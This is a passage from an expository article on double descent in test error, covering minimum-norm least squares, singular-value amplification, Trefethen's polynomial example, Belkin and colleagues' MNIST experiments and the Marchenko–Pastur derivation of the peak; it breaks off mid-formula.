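# Double descent in test error: the 2019 account and the explanation from random-matrix spectra

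## Test error, exact fitting and the smallest-norm solution

Double descent is a pattern in a model's error on new data. As the model gains parameters, the error falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2019). Textbooks had taught the first fall and the rise. Large neural networks seemed to contradict this because they often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. The second fall seemed to reconcile their performance with the textbook curve. Most of the discussion since then has focused on linear regression, where the whole pattern appears and a few lines of algebra explain it.

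### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

A regression problem starts with n training examples, each consisting of an input x (a list of numbers) and a target y. The model is a function $\hat f$ with p adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its squared loss on an example is $(y-\hat f(x))^2$. Training error is the average loss over the n examples used for fitting, and test error is the average loss over new examples from the same source. Fitting lowers training error, but the model's usefulness depends on its test error.

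A model with too few parameters misses real structure, so its training error and test error are both high. As the number of parameters p grows too large, the model starts to fit chance patterns in the training sample, and test error rises even though training error keeps falling. Test error is therefore a U-shaped function of p, and the standard advice was to choose the p that minimizes it. Belkin and colleagues cite a well-known textbook's corollary that a model with zero training error is overfit and will usually predict poorly.

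The usual explanation of the U uses bias and variance. Suppose someone draws many training sets from the same source and fits the model to each. At a fixed input x, the predictions scatter. Bias is the gap between their average and the true mean of y at that input; variance is their spread around their own average. For squared loss the expected error at x splits exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \sigma^2,$$

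where σ² is the noise in the target itself, which no model can remove.

This identity is easy to confuse with the bias-variance *trade-off*, the claim that bias falls and variance rises as a model gets more complex. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, separates the two using k-nearest neighbours, which predicts by averaging the targets of the k closest training examples. Its variance is σ²/k. At an input from the training set, k = 1 has no bias because the nearest example is the point itself, so raising k lowers variance but increases bias. At a new input, the nearest example lies some distance away, and the trade-off can disappear. In Curth's simulation, with 100 training examples and five input variables, bias was U-shaped in k, and raising k from 1 to 10 reduced both bias and variance. Test error was still U-shaped when Curth set the noise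 to zero.

So a test-error curve with two descents conflicts with the trade-off as a general law but is consistent with the decomposition, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out. Curth adds that the second descent requires new test inputs. If the test reuses the training inputs and only the targets are measured again, every model that fits the training data exactly has the same expected error, 2σ², whatever its size, so a second descent cannot occur. Half of that error comes from the noise in the old targets and half from the noise in the new ones.

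### Least squares with too few and too many parameters

Linear regression finds coefficients β that minimise $\|y-X\beta\|^2$, where X is a matrix of inputs with n rows and p columns and y is the vector of targets. The model only has to be linear in the coefficients. The columns of X can hold any fixed functions of the input, such as x, x² and x³, so fitting a polynomial is also linear regression.

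When n exceeds p, there are more equations than unknowns and usually no exact fit. If no column of X is a linear combination of the others, there is a unique least-squares solution, $\hat\beta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. At p = n, the interpolation threshold, the ratio γ = p/n is 1 and the system usually has exactly one solution, with zero training error. When p exceeds n, there are infinitely many exact fits, and the training data alone can't distinguish between them.

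Suppose a linear model with two coefficients is fitted to one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. Any pair of coefficients with $b_1+2b_2=5$ fits it perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−95, 50). At the new input (1, 0), these four models predict 5, 3, 1 and −95. Their training error is identical, so choosing between them requires another rule. The minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Here it is (1, 2), with a sum of 5, compared with 25, 10 and 11,525 for the others.

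The pseudo-inverse $X^+$ applies this rule to any matrix $X$. The formula $\hat\beta=X^+y$ gives the ordinary least-squares solution when that is unique, and $X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$ when $p$ exceeds $n$ and the rows of $X$ are linearly independent. The same formula applies on both sides of the threshold, so it is fair to draw the two sides as a single curve.

Gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind neural-network training, reaches the same solution when it starts from zero, even with no penalty on large coefficients. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give a short proof in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Each step adds a multiple of $X^\top(y-X\beta)$, which is a combination of the training inputs. Coefficients that start at zero therefore stay in the space those inputs span, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit in that space.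 In the small example, every step is a multiple of (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the coefficients go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and converge to (1, 2). If they start at (2, −1) instead, they converge to (3, 1), which is also an exact fit, because the steps never change the component at right angles to (1, 2).

### Why small singular values magnify errors

The singular value decomposition splits the action of a matrix into separate stretches. For any X, there are perpendicular unit directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in the space of coefficients and $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in the space of targets such that X maps each $v_j$ to $d_j u_j$, where $d_j \ge 0$ is the singular value. A large $d_j$ means that the training inputs vary a lot along $v_j$. When $d_j$ is tiny, they hardly vary in that direction, so the data give very little information about the coefficient there.

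Fitting runs the stretch backwards. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, writes the minimum-norm solution as

$$\hat\beta=\sum_{d_j>0} v_j\,\frac{1}{d_j}\,\langle u_j,y\rangle .$$

The component of the smallest-norm solution along $v_j$ is the component of the targets along $u_j$ divided by $d_j$. If $d_j$ is 0.01, an error of 0.1 in that component of the targets becomes an error of 10 in the coefficients. For a new input with an ordinary-sized component along $v_j$, the error in the prediction is magnified by a similar factor.

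The targets can be written as $y=X\beta^*+e$, where β* is the coefficient vector that would do best on new data and e is the error that remains even with those coefficients. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* points out that e may be random noise or a fixed pattern that the model class cannot express. Dividing by $d_j$ affects both in the same way. Past the threshold, there is a second source of error. With n examples, the data cover at most n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm rule sets the coefficients in all the others to zero, whether or not zero is correct. The resulting error is a bias and is unrelated to small singular values.

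Singular values tend to be smallest near p = n, and for random inputs, a law about the eigenvalues of large random matrices predicts how small they get. They recover as p grows further, because once p has reached n, adding a column to X cannot shrink any of its n singular values. It also cannot raise the minimum norm, since the old solution with a zero appended still fits. Hastie's demonstration uses 100 examples and a basis of spline functions, which are smooth piecewise polynomials. Test error rose to about 2,000 near 100 parameters and then fell. The small singular values grew between 100 and 270 parameters.

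Ridge regression attacks the small values directly. It minimises $\|y-X\beta\|^2+\lambda\|\beta\|^2$, and the penalty λ changes the multiplier in the formula from $1/d_j$ to $d_j/(d_j^2+\lambda)$. With λ = 0.01, a singular value of 0.01 now multiplies errors by about 1, where before it multiplied them by 100, while for a singular value of 10 the multiplier barely moves. No direction can have a multiplier above $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, which is 5 in this case. The price is bias, since the penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero. As λ shrinks to zero the ridge solution becomes the minimum-norm one, hence the name "ridgeless" regression. (Hastie and colleagues divide the first term by n, so for the same fit their λ is n times smaller.)

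### Trefethen's polynomial

All of this appears in an example with one input variable and no randomness. In the one-page note *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) sampled the function tanh(10x), a smooth step from about −1 to about 1, at 51 equally spaced points between −1 and 1. Trefethen then fitted the samples by least squares with polynomials of every degree from 0 to 100. A polynomial of degree k has k + 1 coefficients, so the interpolation threshold is at degree 50, where there are as many coefficients as points. Trefethen measured error as the largest gap between fit and function anywhere in the interval, which is stricter than an average of squares.

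At first, the fit improves as the degree rises. Somewhere before about degree 20 it starts to get worse, because the polynomials swing widely between sample points near the ends of the interval. Numerical analysts have known about these swings, called the Runge phenomenon, since 1901. At degree 50 the error exceeds 10⁷, even though the function's values stay between −1 and 1. The error then falls from degree 50 to degree 58.

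The samples contain no noise, and Trefethen notes that rounding errors do not contribute to the peak. The residual error is the part of tanh(10x) that no polynomial of the given degree can match, and small singular values magnify it. *Double Descent in LS*, a similar noise-free demonstration, evaluates 99 polynomials at 100 equally spaced points and shows that roughly the last 15 singular values of the resulting matrix are very small.

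Trefethen notes that the error in the second descent never goes to zero as the degree grows, that the fit is still not close far past the threshold, and that for a problem this simple, underdetermined least squares cannot compete with methods designed for the job. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*, prove a stronger result for the Chebyshev polynomials, the basis Trefethen used. For any fixed set of samples, the minimum-norm fit tends to the zero function in mean square as the degree goes to infinity. A function with a very thin spike at each sample can match every target and be zero almost everywhere else, and a polynomial of high enough degree can approximate it. In this basis, small coefficients correspond to a small average square, so the minimum-norm fit is at least as small. Even if the target is the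 constant function 1, the fit falls towards zero between the samples.

That theorem also covers tanh(10x). By symmetry, the best constant fit to Trefethen's samples is zero, so the mean squared error of the exact minimum-norm solution ends up back at its degree-0 value. Its descent from the peak therefore largely reverses the sharp rise at p = n.

A different norm can change that result. Trefethen reports a better fit after penalising the higher degrees more heavily. *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) reports a similar result for Runge's test function, sampled at random points. The plain minimum-norm fit was poor, but norms that penalised rapid oscillation strongly enough gave fits past the threshold that beat the best one below it. The height of the peak depends on the singular values and the residual error, while the quality of the fit far past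 the threshold depends on whether the function that generated the data has a small norm under the chosen definition.

Trefethen traces the first half of the curve to 1901 and the second to the 1970s, when algorithms for the singular value decomposition made the pseudo-inverse practical. He asks whether anyone had put the two halves together before 2019. Belkin and colleagues proposed the same curve as an explanation of why very large models predict well. But 51 samples of a smooth function are enough to produce it, which raises the question of whether double descent reveals something about learning or only about nearly square matrices.

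## Fourier features and small neural networks on MNIST: the 2019 experiments

Trefethen's 51 samples came from a known smooth function. Seven years earlier, Belkin and colleagues had shown the same curve on the kind of data that machine learning usually deals with. Their two main experiments use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. In one they fitted a model that is linear in its coefficients, so the least-squares algebra applies to it directly. In the other they trained a small neural network, where most of that algebra fails. (They also reported the pattern for decision trees and boosting, with model size measured in another way.)

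### Random Fourier features on 10,000 images

The linear model is a sum of waves with random directions and frequencies, called random Fourier features. For an image x, written as a list of 784 pixel values, the model is

$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\, e^{i\langle v_k,\,x\rangle}.$$

Each $v_k$ is a list of 784 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/σ, with σ = 5 for MNIST. The inner product $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the exponential turns that sum into a wave whose real part is a cosine and whose imaginary part is a sine. A larger σ gives slower waves, so a small change to the image changes the output less. Fitting adjusts only the coefficients $a_k$ and leaves the $v_k$ as drawn, so the model is a random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. The fit is a linear regression on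 a matrix with one row per image and one column per wave.

MNIST has ten classes, so Belkin and colleagues turned each label into ten targets, 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. Each digit had its own N coefficients, but all ten regressions used the same Fourier features. They minimised the squared loss summed over the ten outputs. When many coefficient vectors fitted the training data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm.

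The experiment used 10,000 training images and varied N, the number of random Fourier features. As N grew, test error first followed the textbook U, then climbed to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model could not classify new digits. Past the peak, test error fell quickly to below the lowest point of the U. The experiment also included the limit of infinitely many features, which is a Gaussian kernel machine. It predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between the new image and each training image, and it had lower test error than the random-feature model at every finite N.

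Belkin and colleagues plotted the norm of the coefficients next to the error. The norm rose until N = 10,000, where the error also peaked, and then fell. According to Belkin's survey *Fit without fear* (2021), the norm then levels off at the norm of the kernel machine.

This peak comes where the number of unknowns equals the number of equations, so its position depends on how one counts features. A fit in complex numbers has to match the target with its real part and zero with its imaginary part. This gives 2n real equations for 2N real unknowns, so the peak is at N = n. Liao, Couillet and Mahoney (2020), in *A Random Matrix Analysis of Random Fourier Features*, instead gave each random vector one cosine column and one sine column with real coefficients. This gave n equations for 2N unknowns and moved the peak to N = n/2. Belkin and colleagues describe their class as real-valued functions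 with 2N real parameters, which would suggest a peak at 5,000, but the peak they report at 10,000 matches the complex count.

The same curve appeared on 10,000-example subsets of four other datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), TIMIT (recorded speech) and 20-Newsgroups (online discussion posts). On MNIST and SVHN, Belkin and colleagues also replaced the waves with random ReLU features, $\max(\langle v_k,x\rangle,0)$, which are zero on one side of a random plane and rise linearly on the other. The error and norm curves looked very similar to those for the waves.

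The 2019 experiments also included a synthetic test with a known true function, run with and without noise in the targets. Each model fitted waves at N randomly drawn frequencies to 256 points on a circle, and results were averaged over 20 repetitions. Test error and norm both peaked at N = 256, and the largest models had lower test error than the best model with N below 256.

### A network with about 50 hidden units

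In the second experiment Belkin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, and this time they fitted both layers. Each of the H hidden units has 784 weights and a constant term. Each of the ten outputs has H weights and a constant term. The total is

$$785H + 10(H+1) = 795H + 10$$

parameters. The network has to match ten targets for each of 4,000 images, or nK = 40,000 numbers, where K is the number of classes. Setting 795H + 10 equal to 40,000 gives H ≈ 50.3. A network with 50 hidden units has 39,760 parameters and one with 51 has 40,555, so the expected threshold is at about 50 units. If the first layer were random and frozen, each output would have only H + 1 adjustable numbers for its 4,000 targets, and the threshold would be near 4,000 units.

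Belkin and colleagues marked the threshold at 40,000 parameters and reported a curve much like the one for Fourier features, with a peak at the threshold and a second descent beyond it. This result is harder to interpret because no formula gives the best network of a given size. They trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps computed from a few examples at a time. In small networks, it often gets stuck short of the lowest possible training error, at a point that depends on the random starting weights. A larger network can then end up with a higher training error than a smaller one, and this variation can hide the curve.

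To remedy this, they reused weights. Below the threshold, each network started from the trained weights of the next smaller one, and only the added units started at random. This ensured that training error fell as the networks grew. Above the threshold, every network started from random weights. Below the threshold, they also cut the step size by 10% every 500 passes through the data and stopped once the network classified every training image correctly, or after 6,000 passes. Above it, they kept the step size constant and always made 6,000 passes.

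So the training procedure changed exactly where the second descent was supposed to begin. Sa-Couto, Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning*, tested whether this mattered, using 4,200 MNIST images. When they kept reusing weights past the threshold, test error continued to rise, with no change at nK. When they stopped reusing weights at other network sizes, test error dropped at those sizes instead. They interpret a chain of reused weights as equivalent to very long training, so that the first network trained from fresh weights is like one whose training stopped early.

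That is a serious problem for the network curve with weight reuse but a much smaller one for the curve without it. Belkin and colleagues also trained networks of every size from random starting weights, and they describe the double descent there as "still clearly discernible", although results varied much more between runs and training error no longer fell steadily. I trust this noisier curve more than the smooth one, but the step size and stopping rule may still have changed at the threshold. Sa-Couto and colleagues don't dispute that large networks predict well, and their own networks, all trained with early stopping, tended to improve with size.

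Later attempts with similar networks have had mixed results. *Mitigating deep double descent by concatenating inputs* (2021) reproduced the MNIST set-up and found the curve. Joining different images into pairs removed it, while joining each image to itself left it almost unchanged. Gu (2024), in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, trained two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST images with a different loss and reported the curve with added label noise. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) describes networks of this type, trained with the optimiser AdamW on 100 to 60,000 images, and reports only a second descent. Those networks could fit every training set with ten hidden units or fewer. Ten units have 7,960 parameters, while nK for 60,000 images is 600,000, which suggests that nK is at best a rough guide to the size needed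 once the first layer can learn.

### Smoother exact fits in a larger class

Every model past the threshold has zero training error, so training error cannot explain why the larger ones predict better. Belkin and colleagues' explanation is that a larger class of functions contains additional exact fits, some of which are smoother. If the fitting method picks the smoothest exact fit available and the true pattern is also smooth, predictions should improve as the class grows. They present this as a form of Occam's razor, with a small norm as the measure of simplicity.

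*Fit without fear* extends to any class of functions the earlier point that an extra column cannot raise the minimum norm. If $S_1$ is the set of exact fits in one class and $S_2$ the set in a larger class that contains it, then for any fixed norm

$$\min_{f\in S_2}\|f\| \;\le\; \min_{f\in S_1}\|f\| .$$

As with Trefethen's polynomials, whether a smaller norm also means a smaller test error depends on how well the norm suits the problem.

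Belkin and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten data points on a line and random ReLU features, whose sums are piecewise linear. The exact fit has a norm of about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000. The second fit is still piecewise linear but looks much smoother.

These norms include a factor of √N. Without it, the comparison would mean little, since a plain coefficient norm can shrink just because the model spreads the same function over more features. For example, duplicating every feature and splitting each coefficient equally between the two copies leaves the function unchanged but halves the sum of squared coefficients. Multiplying by √N cancels this effect, but it also weakens the guarantee. Appending a feature with coefficient zero leaves the plain norm unchanged and slightly raises the scaled one, so the inequality alone does not force the scaled norm down, and the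 drop from 695 to 159 is an empirical result.

Sa-Couto and colleagues tested the explanation more directly, using random ReLU features on 3,000 MNIST images. They added a tiny penalty ($\lambda = 10^{-8}$) on the distance between the coefficients and a chosen point. With the point at the origin, the penalty favoured the exact fit with the smallest norm, and test error showed double descent. They then moved the point progressively farther from the origin, keeping the features, images and number of parameters the same. The penalty now favoured exact fits with larger norms, and test error past the threshold rose until the second descent disappeared. In this model, the extra parameters helped only when combined with a rule that picked small coefficients.

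Belkin and colleagues make a weaker claim about the neural network than about Fourier features. When only the last layer is trained, gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm solution. They cite evidence that training all layers similarly tends toward small norms, and they call the second descent "compatible with" that conjecture. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives a more recent version of the simplicity argument, based on compression instead of the norm, in which larger networks in the second descent fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible.

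### Theorem 1 and its limits

Belkin and colleagues prove one result in support of the small-norm account. Let $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ be the space of functions that belongs to the Gaussian kernel, with its own norm. Suppose the true function h* lies in this space, the n training inputs are uniform random points in a d-dimensional cube, and every target is exactly h*(x), with no noise. Then, with high probability, every function h in the space that fits the data exactly satisfies

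$$\sup_x |h(x)-h^*(x)| \;<\; A\,e^{-B\,(n/\log n)^{1/d}}\,\big(\|h^*\|+\|h\|\big),$$

where A and B are positive constants. The left side is the largest error anywhere in the cube.

The proof uses the difference f = h − h*. Both functions pass through all the training points, so f is zero at each of them. Its norm is at most ‖h*‖ + ‖h‖. A function with a bounded norm in this space cannot move far from zero and back over a short distance. As n grows, the gaps between the random points in the cube shrink, so f has to stay small everywhere. The exact fit with the smallest norm has the smallest bound, and its norm is at most ‖h*‖ because h* is itself an exact fit.

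That last step fails when the labels are noisy, because the true function no longer passes through the data and an exact fit may need a much larger norm to follow the errors. Experiments suggest that the harm can be limited in practice. *Fit without fear* shows kernel machines that fit the training labels exactly and stay close to the best achievable error even after the experimenters randomised 80% of the labels. But the theorem does not cover noisy labels, and the survey calls their analysis subtle and recent.

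The bound is also very weak for inputs as high-dimensional as MNIST images. With d = 784, the term $(n/\log n)^{1/d}$ is about 1.009 for n = 10,000 and about 1.014 for a million images. In one dimension, 10,000 points give a value above 1,000. Real digits occupy a small part of the space of possible images, so their effective dimension may be far lower, but the theorem assumes inputs spread over the whole cube. For MNIST, the theorem therefore supports a preference for small norms but doesn't predict how large the error will be.

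### Conditions that made the peak visible

Belkin and colleagues used almost no explicit regularisation. The only exception they mention is a ridge penalty of $4\times10^{-6}$ for ReLU features on SVHN, which kept the computation stable near the threshold. Liao and colleagues showed that a larger penalty can remove the peak in test error. With Fourier features and 500 MNIST images of threes and sevens, the peak was sharp at penalties of $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-3}$ but absent at 0.2, which is close to the best value for that problem.

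Squared loss makes the threshold easy to define, because an exact fit means that every output equals its target. With cross-entropy, the more common loss for classifiers, the loss can keep falling as the outputs grow, even after the network classifies every training image correctly, and it never reaches zero. Experimenters who use cross-entropy therefore have to define "fitting the data" by the number of misclassified training images or by some small value of the loss.

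The size of the peak also depends on how precisely the model fits the training data. Belkin and colleagues solved the random-feature regressions directly. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (Liu and Flanigan, 2023) compared a direct solution with gradient methods for random features on MNIST. At the peak, the direct solution did little better than random guessing on the test set, while stochastic gradient descent produced only a slight bump in test error. Low learning rates and large batches could remove the bump entirely, and ten times as many training steps brought it back. In those runs the models usually had to train 200 to 400 times longer than it took to reach zero training error, which few people would do in practice.

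The random-feature curves come from single runs, which Belkin and colleagues justify by saying that the results were highly consistent. The network curves are averages of five runs. A single run is enough to locate a sharp peak but gives a poor estimate of its typical height, because the smallest singular value of a nearly square random matrix varies a good deal between draws.

These conditions are also central to Belkin and colleagues' explanation of why the curve had attracted so little attention. Seeing it requires a family of models that can grow past the number of training examples. Classical work on linear regression usually assumed a small, fixed set of features. Statisticians who used richer families nearly always smoothed or regularised them, which lowers or hides the peak. Random Fourier features could have shown it, but people used them to approximate kernel machines with less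 computation, and they save computation only when N is much smaller than n. Some analyses recommended N proportional to √n log n, which for 10,000 examples is roughly 900 features if the constant is 1. With neural networks, the peak is narrow enough to miss between two tested sizes, small networks depend heavily on their starting weights, and people usually stop training when the error on held-out data stops improving. The curve had been neglected but not entirely missed, since the paper cites earlier observations of the transition in neural networks.

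Belkin and colleagues also estimated that many of the successful networks of the time were too small to reach the peak of their curve. ImageNet, the leading image-recognition benchmark, has about a million training images and a thousand classes, so nK is about a billion. Many ImageNet networks had fewer parameters than that, which puts them to the left of the peak, and Belkin and colleagues concluded that the classical U described them better. The estimate assumes that fitting the training data takes nK parameters, but the ten-unit MNIST networks suggest that trained networks may need far fewer.

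### What a small norm does not explain

The inequality for nested classes compares only exact fits, so it applies only from the threshold onwards. There it gives a reason for test error to fall, which Sa-Couto and colleagues' experiment supports. It does not explain why the norm is so large at N = n. A curve with a slightly raised norm at the threshold and a gentle decline afterwards would satisfy the inequality just as well as one whose test error reaches the level of random guessing. At the threshold, a linear model usually has only one exact fit, so a preference for small norms cannot affect which fit is chosen.

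Belkin and colleagues offer a separate and looser explanation for the peak. They say that near the threshold, a model has to use features that are absent or only weakly present in the data to achieve an almost perfect fit. This is close to the explanation based on small singular values, but they do not calculate how small those values become, so their explanation cannot predict the height of the peak.

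The norm of the coefficients does not fully determine the test error either. *The φ Curve* (2025) works out test error as a function of the norm for linear and random-feature regression. The double descent disappears when test error is plotted this way, but at the same norm, models with more parameters than examples still have consistently lower test error than models with fewer.

Liao and colleagues explain the peak without relying on smoothness. They prove that the test error of Fourier-feature regression at 2N = n grows without limit as the ridge penalty goes to zero, again because of division by very small singular values. The proof requires only bounded targets and mild conditions on the images, and the result holds unless the test images are nearly copies of the training images.

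## Linear regression with random inputs: deriving the peak

Division by small singular values can explain the height of the peak if we know how small they get. Probability theory gives these values in advance for random inputs, without the computation that Trefethen's polynomials require. The whole test-error curve then follows from n, p, the noise level and the length of the true coefficient vector.

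### Excess error for Gaussian inputs

Suppose the entries of X are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The targets are $y=X\beta^*+\varepsilon$, where β* contains the true coefficients and the noise terms in ε are independent with variance σ². Let r² be the squared length of β*.

A new input x has the same distribution as the training inputs, so the average of $(x^\top\hat\beta-x^\top\beta^*)^2$ over new inputs is exactly $\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|^2$. This is the excess error, meaning the test error minus the noise σ² in the new target. The question is now how far the fitted coefficients are from the true ones. Putting the targets into $\hat\beta=X^+y$ gives

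$$\hat\beta-\beta^* \;=\; -(I-X^+X)\,\beta^* \;+\; X^+\varepsilon .$$

The first term is the part of β* in directions the training inputs do not cover. The second is the noise multiplied by the pseudo-inverse. The two terms are orthogonal, so the squared error is the sum of their squared lengths, which are the bias and the variance.

Below the threshold, the training inputs span all p dimensions and the bias is zero. Above it, they span only an n-dimensional subspace. Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so projecting any fixed vector onto this subspace keeps, on average, a fraction n/p of its squared length. The minimum-norm solution has no component outside the subspace and omits the part of β* that lies there, so the bias term is r²(1 − n/p), or r²(1 − 1/γ).

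For the variance, the pseudo-inverse divides the noise component along each $u_j$ by the singular value $d_j$. Each component has variance σ², so the total is σ² times the sum of $1/d_j^2$. The sample covariance matrix $X^\top X/n$ has eigenvalues $\ell_j=d_j^2/n$, and in terms of these

$$\text{variance} \;=\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{\ell_j>0}\frac{1}{\ell_j}.$$

Below the threshold, the sum has p terms, so the variance is σ²γ times the average inverse eigenvalue. Above it, only n eigenvalues are non-zero, so the sum has n terms and the variance is σ² times the average of their inverses.

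The true covariance matrix of these inputs is the identity, whose eigenvalues are all 1. If the sample covariance matched it, the variance below the threshold would be σ²γ, which rises gradually to σ² at p = n, with no peak. The peak comes entirely from the scatter of the sample eigenvalues around 1. Compared with an eigenvalue of 1, an eigenvalue of 0.01 raises the sum of reciprocals by 99, while one of 1.99 lowers it by only about 0.5.

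### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out that scatter in 1967. Let n and p grow together with p/n fixed at γ. The eigenvalues then fill the interval from $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ to $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$ with density

$$f(\ell)=\frac{\sqrt{(\ell_+-\ell)(\ell-\ell_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\,\ell},$$

where $\ell_-$ and $\ell_+$ are the two ends. When γ is above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero and the density describes the others. Averaging 1/ℓ over the non-zero eigenvalues gives 1/(1 − γ) below the threshold and 1/(γ − 1) above it.

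| γ = p/n | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Average inverse | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 1.11 | 0.11σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 2.91 | 2 | σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 3.80 | 10 | 9σ² |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.002 | 4.20 | 10 | 10σ² |
| 2 | 0.17 | 5.83 | 1 | σ² |
| 10 | 4.68 | 17.3 | 0.11 | 0.11σ² |

At γ = 0.9 the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue is near 380, but the average inverse is only 10 because few eigenvalues lie close to the lower end. At γ = 1 the eigenvalue density grows like $1/(\pi\sqrt{\ell})$ as ℓ approaches zero, which puts enough eigenvalues near zero to make the average of 1/ℓ infinite.

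The variance is the same at γ and at 1/γ. Transposing a matrix of independent Gaussian entries gives another such matrix with the same singular values, so a problem with 100 examples and 200 parameters is as well conditioned as one with 200 examples and 100 parameters.

Adding the bias gives the limit that Hastie and colleagues state in their first theorem:

$$\text{excess error}\;\to\;\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{for } \gamma<1,\\[2ex] r^2\Big(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\Big)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \text{for } \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

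Their proof assumes only that the entries of X are independent, with mean zero, variance one and a finite moment of order slightly above four, so the entries need not be normal. They also tested strongly dependent features, made by passing a few Gaussian variables through a random neural-network layer. The limit is the same when the activation has no linear part, as with a shifted absolute value.

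### The same peak from distances between columns

We can see the divergence without using the density. The sum of $1/d_j^2$ is the trace of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, whose j-th diagonal entry is $1/h_j^2$, where $h_j$ is the distance from column j to the space spanned by the other columns. Those columns span p − 1 of the n dimensions, so the part of column j perpendicular to them has n − p + 1 independent standard normal coordinates, and $h_j^2$ is the sum of their squares.

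The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares has average 1/(k − 2) if k is at least 3, and infinite average if k is 1 or 2. The average variance is therefore σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p up to n − 2. Above the threshold, the same reasoning applied to the rows gives σ²n/(p − n − 1). For p = n − 1, n and n + 1, the average is infinite. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) uses the equivalent fact about random matrices to get an exact formula for any sample size. Each fit still has a finite error, but the average is infinite because occasional draws have a column lying almost inside the span of the others, and those draws dominate the average.

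The location of the peak doesn't depend on random inputs. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) points out that for any matrix, adding a column cannot raise the smallest singular value while p is below n. Past n, as noted earlier, a new column cannot lower it, so if the value dips, it is lowest at p = n. However, it may not dip at all. McKelvey's example fits sine and cosine waves to ten equally spaced samples. If the first ten frequencies are multiples of 1/10, the columns are perpendicular and all the singular values are equal. The variance of a prediction is then σ²p/10, which reaches only σ² at the threshold. If the frequencies are instead spaced 1/30 apart, neighbouring waves are nearly alike over the samples, and small singular values appear. Random columns are somewhere between these cases, but close enough to dependent at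 p = n that the average variance is infinite.

### The shape of the curve when every feature matters

When r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the signal is 25 times as strong as the noise. The excess error is 0.04 at γ = 0.5 and 0.36 at γ = 0.9, and it diverges at γ = 1. Past the threshold it falls to 0.36 at γ = 1.25, then rises to 0.54 at γ = 2 and 0.90 at γ = 10, approaching 1, the excess error from predicting zero for every input.

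The second rise comes from the bias, which increases with γ because the training inputs cover a smaller share of the directions. Meanwhile, the variance falls with 1/(γ − 1). If the signal is no stronger than the noise, the fall in variance always outweighs the rise in bias, so the error keeps decreasing as γ grows. Hastie and colleagues show that it still stays above the error of predicting zero.

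The squared norm of the fit above the threshold is r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). In the example, it drops from 0.96 at γ = 1.25 to 0.10 at γ = 10, while the excess error rises from 0.36 to 0.90. A smaller norm goes with a worse model here because the true coefficient vector has length 1 and the fit is shrinking towards zero.

The formula also has no first descent. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, explains that this is because the prediction problem changes along the horizontal axis. With r² held fixed, a model with ten parameters is fitted to data generated from exactly ten coefficients, and a model with a thousand parameters is fitted to data generated from a thousand. The small model omits no relevant features, so extra parameters have no missing structure to capture. A curve of growing models on one fixed problem requires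 features that the smaller models leave out.

### How ridge keeps the sum finite

With a ridge penalty λ, each term $1/d_j^2$ in the variance becomes

$$\frac{d_j^2}{(d_j^2+\lambda)^2}.$$

Each term is the square of the ridge multiplier, which never exceeds $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, so no term is larger than $1/(4\lambda)$. At most $n$ terms are non-zero, so the variance is at most $\sigma^2 n/(4\lambda)$, however close to singular the matrix is.

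With n = p = 100 and λ = 1, the bound is 25σ², whereas the average without a penalty is infinite. McKelvey notes that the penalised fit no longer passes exactly through the training data. Hastie and colleagues find that the best-tuned penalty removes the peak from this model.

### Choosing features in random order or strongest first

Belkin, Hsu and Xu study a fixed problem with D independent Gaussian features, all of which may affect the target. The model uses p of them and ignores the others. The ignored features are independent of the included ones, so to the model their contribution looks just like noise. The residual error is $R_p=\sigma^2+\|\beta^*_{\text{left out}}\|^2$, the noise plus the squared coefficients left out. The average total error, including the noise in the new target, is exactly

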